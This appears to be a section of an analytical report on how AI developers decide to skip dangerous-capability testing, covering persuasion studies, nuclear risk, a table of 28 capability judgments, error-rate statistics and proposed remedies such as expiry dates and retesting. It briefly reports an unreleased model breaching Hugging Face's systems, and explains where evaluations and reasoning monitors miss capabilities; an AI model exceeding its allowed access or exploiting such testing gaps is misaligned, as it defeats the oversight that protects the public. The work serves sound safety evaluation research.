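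Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explain in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that the addition builds on Google's research into how generative AI manipulates people. They cite no test score as the reason. Google added the domain because it could describe a way for a capable model to cause severe harm, whether or not any existing model was close to doing so.

Google agrees with OpenAI about some of the facts, noting that harm from manipulation would develop relatively slowly and that society could defend itself. Google uses these points to argue against expensive security for the model's weights, the numbers someone would need to steal to run a copy. OpenAI treats the same kind of consideration as a condition for tracking a domain at all. Google's approach seems better for deciding what to measure. Slow harm is a good reason to choose cheaper safeguards, but a company still needs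 to know how persuasive its model is to judge whether those safeguards are enough.

Listing a domain doesn't guarantee that it will be tested well. Google calls its manipulation threshold exploratory and warns that it may change considerably. The framework gives no scores for the threshold's term "substantially" and does not name the high-stakes settings. It also describes no tests specific to manipulation, only the general procedure of early-warning tests and alert levels it uses for other domains.

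Good tests would be expensive because they need human participants. Suppose participants rate their agreement with a political claim from 0 to 100, and their ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 3.5-point difference between two models, a developer would need about 800 people per model. For a 1.6-point difference, it would need about 3,800. A company that releases a new version every few weeks will be tempted to use automated substitutes or reuse an old result, so a domain can be on the list and still be tested only lightly.

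### Where both lists stood in late 2026

In April 2026, Google kept manipulation on its list and still called the threshold exploratory. It raised the recommended security for a model that reaches the threshold to the level it recommends for weapons and hacking. It also introduced lower warning levels for less extreme harm, but only for weapons and misaligned models, not for manipulation. Google still reports findings on manipulation, and Gemini 3.7 Flash did not reach even the alert level.

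In May 2026, OpenAI added manipulation to a different list, in the Frontier Governance Framework it wrote to comply with Californian and EU law. The entry covers influence operations, election interference and other campaigns to manipulate public opinion. METR's sample framework for developers has the same four risk categories: hacking, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI therefore more likely listed manipulation because of the law than because it had changed its mind about the evidence. When it announced the document, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

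The legal document also sets a much lower threshold for harm. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses in a single incident. A riot that followed a campaign of false messages could exceed that threshold but fall far short of the one in the Preparedness Framework.

For three of the four risks on the legal list (hacking, weapons and loss of control), OpenAI estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and divides each risk into three tiers of ability. For the fourth, manipulation, it has neither estimates nor tiers, and it calls its approach exploratory. It prefers monitoring after release to testing before release because it believes many of the risks depend on how people use the whole system. This is sensible for influence operations, since a campaign's success depends on accounts, audiences and money as well as on arguments.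 But monitoring covers only OpenAI's own services, and it begins only once the model is in use.

The Preparedness Framework may soon change. In August, after one of its unreleased models had breached the AI company Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the document. Most of the document dates to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) discusses monitoring, alignment and security, but does not mention persuasion. On 1 September, OpenAI judged in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking, and still linked to the April 2025 framework for the definition of that level.

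### What made models more persuasive

Shortly before OpenAI's decision, the best public evidence suggested that persuasive ability was levelling off. For *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had 24 models of very different sizes write short political messages and showed them to 25,982 people. The largest models were only slightly more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. Most of that advantage came from writing coherently and staying on topic, which the leading models already did almost perfectly. A developer that extrapolated from these results would have expected little further gain in persuasiveness.

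Hackenburg and colleagues published a larger study that July, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. In three experiments, 76,977 people discussed political issues with AI models instead of reading a single message. The experiments covered 19 models and 707 issues, and the researchers measured how far people's views moved towards the position the model argued for.

Model size still mattered only modestly. A tenfold increase in training computation was associated with a gain of about 1.6 percentage points. Post-training and prompting had larger effects, raising persuasiveness by as much as 51% and 27% respectively. The most effective prompt was an instruction to fill arguments with facts and evidence. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people had feared most, added little.

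The study also compared the August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o. The later version was about 3.5 points more persuasive, though the two were presumably the same size. If each tenfold increase in training computation adds 1.6 points, a developer would need more than 100 times as much computation to get that gain from size alone. The later version was already in use when OpenAI dropped persuasion in April, but nobody had yet published the comparison.

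The researchers also made a small open model about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. They trained a separate model to predict which of several possible replies would be the most persuasive, then used it to choose the small model's replies. Anyone with modest resources could use a similar method, and no test by OpenAI or rule about its products would prevent it. This supports OpenAI's view that society needs wider defences.

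Results from earlier models would therefore have shown that model size has a weak effect, but missed most of the other factors. The earlier study also tested single messages rather than conversations, which are how people normally use these systems. The mistake resembles the one in hacking tests that gave models no tools, because both experiments held fixed something that later made a large difference.

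The size of the danger is a separate question. Participants were paid to take part in a political conversation, while a real campaign would have to get people to start one and keep talking. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate, which is worrying in itself, though fact-checkers could catch some of the errors. More than a third of the effect remained a month later, so it was more than a passing reaction. Even so, moving people's stated views by several points is a much weaker effect than persuading almost anyone to act against their own interests.

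### Whether the removal was a stale prior

A developer can drop a domain for any of three reasons, and different evidence counts against each.

| Reason for dropping the domain | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Models scored low | A much higher score from a newer model or a better test |
| Severe harm is unlikely even at high ability | A realistic route from that ability to severe harm |
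| Other policies cover the risk | Abuse that those policies failed to prevent or detect |

OpenAI's stated reasons are that harm from persuasion is unlikely to meet its definition of severe harm and that other policies apply. It did not argue that its models were unpersuasive, and its own Medium ratings would have made that difficult. The Hackenburg results show that a forecast based on model size would have failed, but OpenAI did not publish such a forecast or say that it was using one, so the results are not evidence that it relied on an outdated assumption.

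Mowshowitz accepts that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society, but he thinks OpenAI should still track it. He points to the old Critical level, at which a model could talk almost anyone into anything. Such a model could presumably persuade a laboratory worker to hand over a pathogen or a soldier to open fire, and the harm could be severe, sudden and new. OpenAI's claim that persuasion doesn't lead to severe harm is plausible only if models remain well below that level, which OpenAI assumes without saying so.

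That assumption still looks reasonable, since no result in the experiments comes close to the old Critical level. But OpenAI no longer requires a test that would show if the assumption stopped being true. The largest gains in the 2025 study came from post-training, which developers repeat far more often than they train a larger model from scratch.

Outside researchers can supply some of the missing evidence. A university can measure political persuasion without dangerous materials or secret information, so it is much easier to study than biological weapons. The Hackenburg studies are better evidence than many developers' own tests. OpenAI therefore loses less by dropping persuasion than it would by dropping biology. But outsiders usually get a model only after release, with its ordinary refusals in place, and they can take months to publish.

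### Nuclear and radiological weapons

In April 2025, OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological weapons, which it had tracked together with chemical and biological ones, to a research category. It gave a clearer reason for this change, explaining that a working nuclear weapon requires classified expertise, fissile material and specialised equipment, and that nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting.

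The lack of materials remains a good reason even as models improve. A model that does better on a physics exam still can't supply enriched uranium, so a higher score alone would be weak evidence against OpenAI's decision. The lack of expertise is a less durable reason, because a sufficiently capable model might work out some of what governments keep secret. OpenAI would need to revisit that part of the argument as its models get better at physics and engineering.

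The reasons also fit nuclear weapons much better than radiological ones. Someone who wants to spread radioactive material with ordinary explosives doesn't need fissile material or a working weapon design, and hospitals and industry routinely use radioactive sources. OpenAI calls the two risks related but distinct, but nearly all of its explanation is about nuclear weapons. Google still includes both in the same domain as chemical and biological weapons.

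OpenAI promised to develop threat models and tests for its research categories, share summaries of its findings where feasible, and review the evidence periodically. For nuclear and radiological risks, it also planned to consult US national security officials and keep testing whether its models refuse dangerous requests. Persuasion failed the same criteria for tracking as these categories, but OpenAI did not make it a research category. OpenAI said it would continue to study models' persuasive abilities, but the framework does not require a review of the results or specify what findings would put persuasion back on the list.

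## How often such judgments have proved wrong

No developer, evaluator or academic group appears to have published an error rate for judgments that a risk domain can be skipped. The closest work is theoretical. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) built a mathematical model of how dangerous capabilities grow and ran simulations to study how much early warning can come from testing. Its results depend on the model's assumptions and can't show how often real developers have been wrong.

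Calculating an error rate requires the number of skips and the number of those that involved a model already at the threshold. System cards would give a rough count of skips, but the second number is much harder to get.

### Why the errors are hard to count

When a developer skips a domain, it produces no result that could prove it wrong. OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion is an example.

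A later full assessment only partly shows whether earlier decisions to skip testing were wrong. Suppose a developer fully tests one model in January and another in July, skips the domain for two models in between, and finds that the July model has crossed the threshold. That result doesn't establish whether either skipped model had crossed it too. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) warns that a capability can emerge between two scheduled tests, and notes that safety arguments often assume evaluators will see early signs of a dangerous ability before the ability itself appears.

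Outsiders can use later models' test results to confirm that some decisions to skip a risk domain were right, but they can rarely prove such a decision wrong. For example, OpenAI rated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High for hacking, so the much weaker GPT-4.1 was almost certainly below High too. Because errors are harder to prove, the record of these decisions may look better than it is.

In some domains, the absence of visible harm is also weak evidence that such a judgment was right. If a model could do the work of a whole research field, people would probably notice within months. But a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might be available for years before anyone tried to use it that way, because few people want to.

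### Anthropic's changing thresholds

A judgment is also hard to score if the threshold changes before the outcome is clear. Anthropic's policy ends with a log of its changes. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and adapt without human help as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards. It had set that threshold before it had a good sense of the threats, and later decided that the ability did not justify the safeguards. Reaching the threshold would instead lead to more testing and faster preparation of those safeguards. In March 2025, Anthropic split its threshold for AI research into two levels, and in February 2026 it rewrote the whole policy.

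Three more changes followed within five months. In April, Anthropic clarified what it meant by AI doubling the rate of progress, because readers could have taken this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, which does not necessarily make AI improve twice as fast. In Anthropic's example, computing power and better algorithms together normally bring a ninefold gain in a year, so doubling the rate would bring an 81-fold gain.

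In May, Anthropic changed its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" attackers and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic's August risk report found that its models might give relevant attackers significant uplift but did not meet the new threshold. A prediction that the models would cross the threshold by August might therefore have proved wrong only because the threshold changed.

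The new wording is easier to apply in some ways. It describes the attackers as a well-resourced team, perhaps with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, and measures what they could do against what was possible with the best AI models of 2023. That fixed baseline should stop the standard from rising with each new model. But Mowshowitz worries that the threshold now covers only one way a model might help build a weapon, by replacing a rare expert.

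The July change also concerned AI research. Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools doubled the rate of progress while other problems halved it, leaving overall progress unchanged, because it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. That is a sensible aim, but the company still has to estimate how much of any acceleration AI caused, and it acknowledges that the threshold has been difficult to put into practice. METR's November estimate of a roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic is right at the threshold, and its range extends well above and below it.

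Mowshowitz expects companies to change or ignore a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed a threshold when it technically hasn't. He accepts that companies sometimes need to loosen their rules but thinks they should need much stronger reasons to do so, especially when a release is waiting. If he is right about how companies behave, counting official crossings would miss errors in both directions.

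### What "cannot rule out" means for the count

A company can fail to rule out a danger without finding that the danger exists. Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed its biology threshold, and later laboratory evidence suggests that it may not have. Someone counting errors could call Anthropic's judgment a false alarm or a reasonable precaution. But OpenAI also could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, and on 1 September 2026 it judged that the model had reached that level.

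A low rating can also be correct but rest on weak evidence. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its AI research threshold, but acknowledged that this was becoming harder to establish and depended on more subjective assessments than it wanted. The model had reached the top of most of the automated tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found serious problems with Anthropic's employee survey. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer was "<50% chance", so employees who put the chance at 45% and at 1% would have given the same answer. Five people initially chose a higher answer. After Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant,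 four agreed that the chance was below 50%, and the fifth never answered the question directly.

METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but mainly because of its own tests and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report. A simple count would include this as a success, but the same survey could easily miss a more capable model.

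The count also depends on which cases become public. Critics look for bad tests, and people rarely write about a model that turns out to be as harmless as expected. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* gives an example of a bad test from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering problems. On part of it, Anthropic measured scores of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for the newer Sonnet 3.7. METR had already obtained 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6, so better testing raised the score by 0.30, ten times the 0.03 gain from the new model.

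That result shows poor elicitation, but not that either model was dangerous. The same article accepts that the model in Meta's flawed hacking tests was not dangerous, even though Meta's reasoning was wrong.

Companies also have little reason to publicise errors that nobody else could find. Anthropic did disclose in 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing or choosing the best of several answers, but it believed it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models. Other companies may have made similar mistakes without disclosing them, so it is unclear whether the public record contains too many failures or too few.

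### Forecasts with known outcomes

Forecasts of benchmark scores are easier to check than judgments about which risk domains to skip, because the predicted score can be compared with the actual one. Checking them shows how well people predict AI progress, which is only part of deciding whether a domain can be skipped.

*AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reviews forecasts that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned in 2021 for several benchmarks, including MATH, a set of competition maths problems. The forecasters expected the best score on MATH to be 12.7% by June 2022, but it was 50.3%. The forecast would have been too high a day earlier, when the record was about 7%, but a new model called Minerva raised the record to 50% on the day the forecast closed.

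The other forecasts missed by less. Models also beat the forecast on MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice exams, by about 10 percentage points. They did slightly better than expected at recognising actions in videos and slightly worse at classifying images altered to fool them. But the forecasters were too confident, since two of the four results fell outside the range they had thought 90% likely to contain the answer.

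Steinhardt's own forecasts for June 2023 were much better. The best MATH score, 69.6%, was slightly below his median, and the MMLU result was moderately above it. He had made them after Minerva, so he started from a more realistic level. The rules barred models from using calculators, but within weeks a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code reached 84.3% on MATH. An attacker would not have to follow such a rule, so even an accurate benchmark forecast can understate what people can do with a model.

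A larger tournament began in June 2022. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 169 participants and 38 questions resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall, but both underestimated AI progress. Models did much better than both groups had predicted on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a reading test. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters underestimated progress the most.

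A likely reason, according to Steinhardt, is that the superforecasters had failed to anticipate Minerva, which came out around the time they were making their forecasts. The specialists may have heard about it sooner. In the first round, the superforecasters thought there was only a 5% chance that the best MATH score would exceed 55% in 2024. A forecaster could have corrected this outdated estimate by looking up the latest result.

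Forecasters may also have overestimated AI progress at times. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) mentions a 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred.

The most relevant forecasting survey asked 421 people about AI progress in 2025, many of whom worked in AI and expected it to advance quickly. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews their answers. The table shows their median forecasts for the year's best scores.

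| Test | Before the forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning engineering | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software faults | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking puzzles | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, advanced maths | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two forecasts were almost exact and one was too high, but the largest error was on Cybench, the only hacking test. Judging by their written explanations, some forecasters had not extrapolated the existing trend in scores. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores because of the scrutiny they would attract.

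The survey also asked about OpenAI's own risk ratings. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that hacking would rise from Low to Medium and a 65% chance that model autonomy would, and both did. The median forecast that chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk would rise from Medium to High was only 30%, but that happened too. A fourth question, on persuasion, had no answer because OpenAI removed the domain in April.

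These forecasts had an average squared error of 0.26 across the three scored questions, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% to each. Three questions are far too few to judge anyone's skill.

The biology question is also hard to interpret. Epoch AI counts it as a rise to High and concludes that forecasters underestimated how much models could help people without expertise. But OpenAI first gave that rating as a precaution, and forecasters overestimated how much models would help beginners in the Active Site laboratory trial. They may therefore have overestimated the danger even though they underestimated OpenAI's rating.

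The same forecaster can also err in both directions. Cotra, who came third in the survey, overestimated nearly every benchmark for 2025. The exception was FrontierMath, where the best score jumped from 2% to 24% about a week after she made her forecast. But her time-horizon forecast for 2026 soon proved too low.

A more recent forecast concerned tasks that models do without writing out their reasoning. Such tasks matter for safety because people often monitor models by reading that reasoning. Think Fast, a test suite, forecast a time horizon of 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra's time horizon was probably between 15 and 40 minutes, up from about 3 minutes for GPT-5.5.

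The estimate for Astra is rough because the model scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks. Fitting the usual curve gave 2.5 hours. The researchers got 19 minutes by adding ten imaginary benchmarks with very long tasks and assuming that Astra would fail every one of those tasks. If Astra could complete some of them, the researchers' original forecast was even further off.

Most of the large misses in these forecasts were underestimates, and several came just before or after a new method suddenly raised scores. To skip a risk domain safely, a developer needs to know how high the next score could plausibly be, which even an accurate median doesn't show. Forecasters have often set that upper limit too low.

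### A count of 28 judgments

The table lists judgments from 2024 to 2026 about dangerous abilities. A rating is a judgment about a tested model, and a forecast is a judgment about later results. "Too low" means models were more capable, or improved faster, than the judgment implied. "Never tested" means nobody has published an assessment that could show the decision was wrong.

| Date | Type | Judgment | Main evidence | Outcome |
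|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Rating | RAND: planning a biological attack was beyond 2023's models | Planning exercise | Held |
| 2024 | Rating | OpenAI: GPT-4 gave at most mild help with biological threats | Trial with 100 people | Held |
| 2024 | Rating | Meta: models were unlikely to disrupt hacking | Tests without tools | Held |
| 2024 | Rating | OpenAI: GPT-4o and o1 were Low for hacking | Hacking tests | Held |
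| Feb 2025 | Rating | Anthropic: Claude 3.7 Sonnet was below the biology threshold | Planning trial, specialists | Held |
| May 2025 | Rating | Anthropic: Claude Opus 4 might have crossed that threshold | Written tests, specialists | Unclear, perhaps too high |
| July 2025 | Rating | OpenAI: ChatGPT agent should count as High for biology | Precaution | Unclear, perhaps too high |
| Nov 2025 | Rating | OpenAI: GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was below High for hacking | Three hacking tests | Held |
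| Nov 2025 | Rating | Google: Gemini 3 Pro was below the hacking threshold | Google's own tests | Held |
| Feb 2026 | Rating | OpenAI: GPT-5.3-Codex should count as High for hacking | Three hacking tests | Unclear, perhaps too high |
| Feb 2026 | Rating | Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research | Staff survey | Held |
| June 2026 | Rating | METR: GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models | Past trend, OpenAI's figures | Unclear |
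| Mid-2026 | Rating | OpenAI: Astra might be Critical for hacking | Pre-release assessment | Held |
| Sept 2026 | Rating | Anthropic: AI had not doubled its pace of development | Internal measures | Unclear |
| Apr 2025 | Skip | OpenAI: persuasion needed no tracking | Criteria for severe harm | Never tested |
| Apr 2025 | Skip | OpenAI: nuclear and radiological risks needed only study | Scarce materials and expertise | Never tested |
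| Apr 2025 | Skip | OpenAI: GPT-4.1 needed no system card | Not a frontier model | Held, on indirect evidence |
| Aug 2025 | Skip | Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.1 needed no new full assessment | Small step from Opus 4 | Held, on indirect evidence |
| 2026 | Skip | Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.8 needed only automated tests for biology | Result from a stronger model | Never tested |
| Early 2025 | Forecast | Survey: best Cybench score of 62% in 2025 | Forecasters' opinions | Too low |
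| July 2025 | Forecast | Experts: models would match top virologists after 2030 | Expert opinion | Too low |
| 2025 | Forecast | Forecasters: 27% of beginners with AI would finish the laboratory tasks | Expert opinion | Too high |
| Nov 2025 | Forecast | METR: OpenAI's time horizon would stay below 13h25m until April | Past trend | Held for released models |
| Nov 2025 | Forecast | OpenAI: a model would soon be High for hacking | Rising test scores | Held |
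| Nov 2025 | Forecast | AISI: hacking horizons were doubling every 8 months | Past trend | Too low |
| Jan 2026 | Forecast | Cotra: a 24-hour time horizon by December | Past trend | Too low |
| Feb 2026 | Forecast | AISI: hacking horizons were doubling every 4.7 months | Past trend | Too low |
| 2026 | Forecast | Think Fast: 30 minutes without written reasoning by 2030 | Past trend | Probably too low |

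Thirteen judgments held, six were too low, one was too high, five are unclear, and three were never tested. The totals differ greatly by type.

| Type | Held | Too low | Too high | Unclear | Never tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 9 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Skip | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Forecast | 2 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Some of these outcomes are debatable. The two early biology ratings count as correct because, in a planning trial a year later, every plan from the stronger Claude 3.7 Sonnet still contained a critical error. The decisions to skip tests on GPT-4.1 and Opus 4.1 count as correct because stronger models later stayed below a threshold, in hacking for GPT-4.1 and in AI research for Opus 4.1. Those results are weak evidence about other domains, and OpenAI may have tested GPT-4.1 without publishing the results.

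The sample consists of published judgments that received enough attention for others to check them, so it is far from random. Most come from OpenAI, Anthropic and a few evaluators that work with them. Developers that publish little hardly appear, and they may be the ones that skip the most tests. A different selection could easily change the totals.

With those caveats, people seem to have been much better at judging a model they had just tested than at predicting later ones. A skip judgment resembles both tasks, because it concerns a model that already exists but requires the developer to predict what a full assessment would find. That prediction is fairly easy when the new model is only a small step beyond the old one, but when the step is large, the poor record of the forecasts is probably the better guide to how often the judgment will be wrong.

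The three decisions to skip a domain for a particular model were all easy cases. GPT-4.1 was weaker than o3, Opus 4.1 was a minor update, and Opus 4.8 scored below Mythos Preview overall. None shows what happens when a developer skips a domain for a model that is much more capable than earlier ones.

Full assessments give some idea of how often skipping tests would have led to a wrong rating. If OpenAI had carried its last hacking rating forward to each new Codex model instead of testing it, the rating would have been right for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2-Codex. It would have been wrong for GPT-5.3-Codex, if OpenAI was correct to treat that model as High. This error rate of one in three depends heavily on how often the company releases a model. If ten models had come out over the same period and only the last had crossed the threshold, the error rate would have been 10%, but the company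 would still have missed the only crossing.

Even an accurate error rate per release could be misleading, because a developer could lower it by publishing more minor updates. The share of threshold crossings that a developer misses would be a better measure of safety, but too few models have clearly crossed a threshold for anyone to estimate it reliably.

### How much a short record can show

A run of correct judgments is weaker evidence than it may seem. If the true error rate is p, the chance of getting n independent judgments right in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. For ten judgments and an error rate of 26%, that chance is about 5%. A developer with no errors in ten cases can therefore be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about 26%. The general formula for this upper limit is:

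highest plausible error rate = 1 − 0.05^(1 ÷ n)

| Judgments with no errors | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The two skips that held would be compatible with an error rate of up to 78%, even if they had been a random sample. The eight ratings that correctly put a model below a danger level would be compatible with an error rate of up to 31%. A developer that made ten such judgments a year would need almost six years without an error to show that its rate was below 5%. By then its models and tests would have changed so much that the early cases would be weak evidence about the latest ones.

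The cases in the table are also not independent. AISI's two estimates and Cotra's forecast all failed during the same burst of progress in early 2026, so they are closer to one surprise than three. Similarly, ten correct judgments during a calm period could all depend on the same assumption about training, and one new training method could make the next several wrong.

The same arithmetic applies to the tests behind a single rating. Claude Opus 4.6 failed all ten of its attempts at AISI's simulated attack on a company network, but a model that succeeds a quarter of the time would still fail all ten about one time in 18. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* calculates how many attempts testers need to claim that a model's success rate is below a chosen safety limit. For example, to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10%, testers would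 need 29 failures in a row.

Testing several capabilities requires even more attempts. If a developer checks five domains and accepts a 5% chance of wrongly clearing each one, the chance of at least one mistake could be as high as 23%. A standard correction is to accept only a 1% chance in each domain, which raises the number of attempts from 29 to 44. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also describe a method that checks results as they come in and stops once the evidence is strong enough. This method needs up to 40% fewer attempts on average when the model lacks the ability.

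Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published evaluations and found that several widely cited reports of missing capabilities had too few trials to support the policy claims that came with them. Some of the old results that developers carry forward may therefore have been weaker from the start than they looked. More trials would fix that problem, but they would not make up for a poor scaffold or too small an inference budget.

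## Ways to keep old results from being trusted too long

Nobody knows how often developers wrongly skip a domain, so they need ways to find such mistakes early. Several remedies take much less work than a full assessment, but each addresses only some of the errors.

### Expiry dates

A developer can give every result an expiry date, after which it may no longer use that result to skip a domain, even if no new model has come out. METR's six-month projection for OpenAI's models had a limit of this kind. Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on Claude Opus 4 was limited by scope instead. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that its conclusions also applied to future models within a specified scope. A scope limit works only if someone notices when a model falls outside it, which an expiry date doesn't require. A developer can set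 both limits and retest when it reaches either one.

The validity formula gives the last date an old result can be trusted. The next assessment should start earlier, to leave time to run it and to build safeguards if the result is bad. Suppose a domain is two doublings below its threshold and ability doubles every four months, so the old result stays valid for eight months. If an assessment takes one month and safeguards take three, the developer has to start testing within four months of the old result.

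Expiry dates for old results should be earlier when growth speeds up. A LessWrong post, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, puts recent growth in time horizons at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. Two doublings take about 15 months at the older pace and seven at the newer one. The post expected growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027, but the doubling time of 3.6 months reported this November is still equivalent to tenfold a year. It is therefore safer to set earlier dates at the first sign of faster growth and later ones only after a slowdown appears in the data.

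An old result should expire as soon as the developer adopts a new training method, because the growth rate used to set its expiry date came from models trained the old way. The developer is the first to know about the new method, so it can apply this rule without waiting for a measurement.

Short expiry dates require more testing, some of which will only confirm that little has changed. Naam reports that OpenAI's time horizon on its own internal work grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend would predict. If a threshold depends on real research work, an expiry date based on benchmarks could be months too early. But the date could also be too late. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk of losing control of AI even a few months ahead.

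### Retesting an older model

An old score may have been too low from the start, and an expiry date doesn't correct that. To measure the error, a developer can retest an older model with the tools and inference budget the developer uses now. Suppose the previous model scored 30 on the hacking test and the new one scores 55, but the previous model scores 45 when retested. Then 10 of the 25 points came from the better model, and the other 15 were ability that the first test missed. That is a reason to distrust old scores in any other domain the developer tested with the same tools.

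A retest can also show that a first result was too high. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* lists published uplift trials and expresses each result as the score of people with a model divided by the score of people without one. Anthropic included Claude 3.7 Sonnet in three of these trials.

| Model | First weapons-planning trial | Second weapons-planning trial | Virus exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.32 |
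| Claude Sonnet 4 | No figure | 1.7 | No figure |
| Claude Opus 4 | No figure | 2.5 | 1.82 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No figure | No figure | 1.97 |

Comparing Opus 4's ratio of 2.5 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's original 2.1 would suggest a gain of 19%, but the gain was 67% within the second trial, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio was 1.5. Without retesting the older model in that trial, Anthropic could not have separated the improvement in its models from differences between the trials. However, the groups were small and the ratio of 1.5 was not statistically significant, so chance could explain much of the difference.

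Rerunning automated tests on an old model takes little more than computing time, provided the developer has kept a version with most of its refusals removed. The main danger is choosing a model too weak to benefit from the new tools. The Naptime scaffold barely helped GPT-3.5 Turbo but greatly raised GPT-4 Turbo's hacking scores, so a developer who retested only the weaker model would have had reason to think the scaffold hardly mattered. The best model to retest is usually the most recent one that had a full assessment.

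### One hard test per skipped domain

At every release, the developer needs to run at least one test on the new model in every skipped domain, because retesting an old model can't reveal a jump in the new one's capabilities. The test should be hard enough that only a model near the threshold would pass, and should give credit for partial progress, as AISI's 32-step network attack does. If the new model passes or its score rises sharply, the developer would run a full assessment. Otherwise, the developer could keep using the old result until its expiry date, but could not extend that date.

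Running such a test can be cheap. An average AISI hacking attempt costs about $10, so the 29 straight failures needed to conclude that a model's success rate is below 10% would cost about $290 per task. Building the test costs far more, especially if it needs unpublished software flaws. In biology and persuasion, a realistic test may also need human participants, which would make it too slow and expensive to run for every release.

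One test also covers only part of a domain. If a developer had tested only how well models find software flaws, it would have missed the jump in Mythos Preview's ability to exploit them. Even a test of the right skill could miss a jump if the scaffold is poor.

### How hard the tests should be

*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova et al.) uses a mathematical model to estimate how soon testers would notice a dangerous AI system. The model assumes that all dangers fit on a single scale and that each test targets one level of it. A system fails every test above its true level, and may fail some at or below that level because tests are imperfect. The testers' estimate of a system's level is the highest level that any test detects, so it can be too low but never too high.

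The important quantity is test sensitivity, the rate at which tests detect danger at each level. If it has a constant value k above the threshold, then:

chance of having detected the crossing = 1 − e^(−k × d)

Here d is how far the system has risen past the threshold. With k = 0.5, testers have a 39% chance of noticing by the time the system is one level past the threshold, and with k = 2 they have an 86% chance. If sensitivity varies, the total sensitivity between the threshold and the system's true level replaces k × d.

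Bova and colleagues measure detection delay as the average time between a system crossing a threshold and testers detecting the crossing, leaving out crossings that testers never detect. In their example, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is at 5, and systems rise one level per period. "High" sensitivity in the table is four times "low".

| Sensitivity up to level 6 | Sensitivity above level 6 | Average delay in periods | Chance of missing the crossing altogether |
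|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 0.5 | Close to zero |
| Low | Low | 1.5 | Just under 10% |
| High | Very low | Just under 0.5 | About 10% |
| Low | Very low | 1.27 | 40% |

The average delay is shorter in the last row than in the second, but only because testers miss many more crossings. A developer that tracked only the delay would think its testing had improved. If the threshold is above the point where sensitivity drops, testers miss more than 80% of crossings even if their easier tests are excellent.

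In this mathematical model, a skipped domain has a sensitivity of zero, so the chance of detection stays at zero until testing resumes, however dangerous the system becomes.

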